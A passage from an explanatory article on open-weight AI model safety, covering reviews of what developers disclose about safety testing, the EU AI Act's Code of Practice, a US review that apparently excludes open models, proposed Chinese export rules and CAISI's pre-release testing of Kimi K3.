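An outsider can make these judgements only if developers publish the right tests, and few do. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten widely downloaded families of open-weight models from 2025, each from a different developer. Six of the reports mentioned selecting training data for safety, sometimes in a sentence or two. Only OpenAI's gpt-oss came with published tampering tests. None of the ten reports mentioned training models to resist tampering or releasing them in stages.

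These counts cover only what developers disclosed, and a developer may do such work without writing about it. Practice may also have improved since then. The documentation for Z.ai's GLM-4.5 mentioned none of these measures, but Z.ai later described the staged release of GLM-5.3 in some detail.

A newer review suggests that any improvement has been limited. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026) proposed four criteria for testing open-weight models and checked 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four, and most met none. Stephen Casper worked on both reviews, so they aren't fully independent, but they cover different periods and the second is much larger.

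Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that OpenAI justified releasing gpt-oss partly by arguing that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models, and that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests. Developers who later compare their own models with DeepSeek's and Alibaba's have to test those models themselves or guess how dangerous they are.

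### What the rules ask for

The European Union's AI Act partly exempts open models, as Kapoor and colleagues noted. As adopted, the Act does not extend this exemption to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", its category for the most capable ones. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how developers of these models can comply. Commitment 5 covers safety measures, such as those against misuse, and Commitment 6 covers security, such as protecting the weights from theft.

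According to Williams and colleagues, Commitment 6 appears to let a company judge its security risks relative to open models. This makes some sense, since there is little reason to steal a closed model if a better one is free to download. It also means that every strong open release could lower the security standard for closed developers under the Code. Williams and colleagues found it less clear whether companies may make the same comparison for safety risks under Commitment 5.

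The United States asks for less. The Trump administration has started a voluntary safety review for AI models but has published little about it. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open-Weight Models* reports that the review apparently leaves out open-weight models, both Chinese and American, including those from Meta and Reflection AI. The article attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by the chipmaker Nvidia and a new lobby group, the Little Tech Association.

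Chinese rules may matter more for the strongest open models, because Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai develop those models. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* reports that in October 2026 China proposed banning exports of technology that uses AI to generate malware and restricting exports of tools that use AI to find security flaws. The draft was still open for comment. Its effect on open models would depend on whether publishing a general-purpose model's weights counts as exporting such a tool.

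Once the public can use an open-weight model through an API or download its weights, CAISI can examine it without any of these rules, as it did with GLM-5.2. The Kimi K3 results came out four days before the planned release, early enough to inform the decision, which was still Moonshot's to make.
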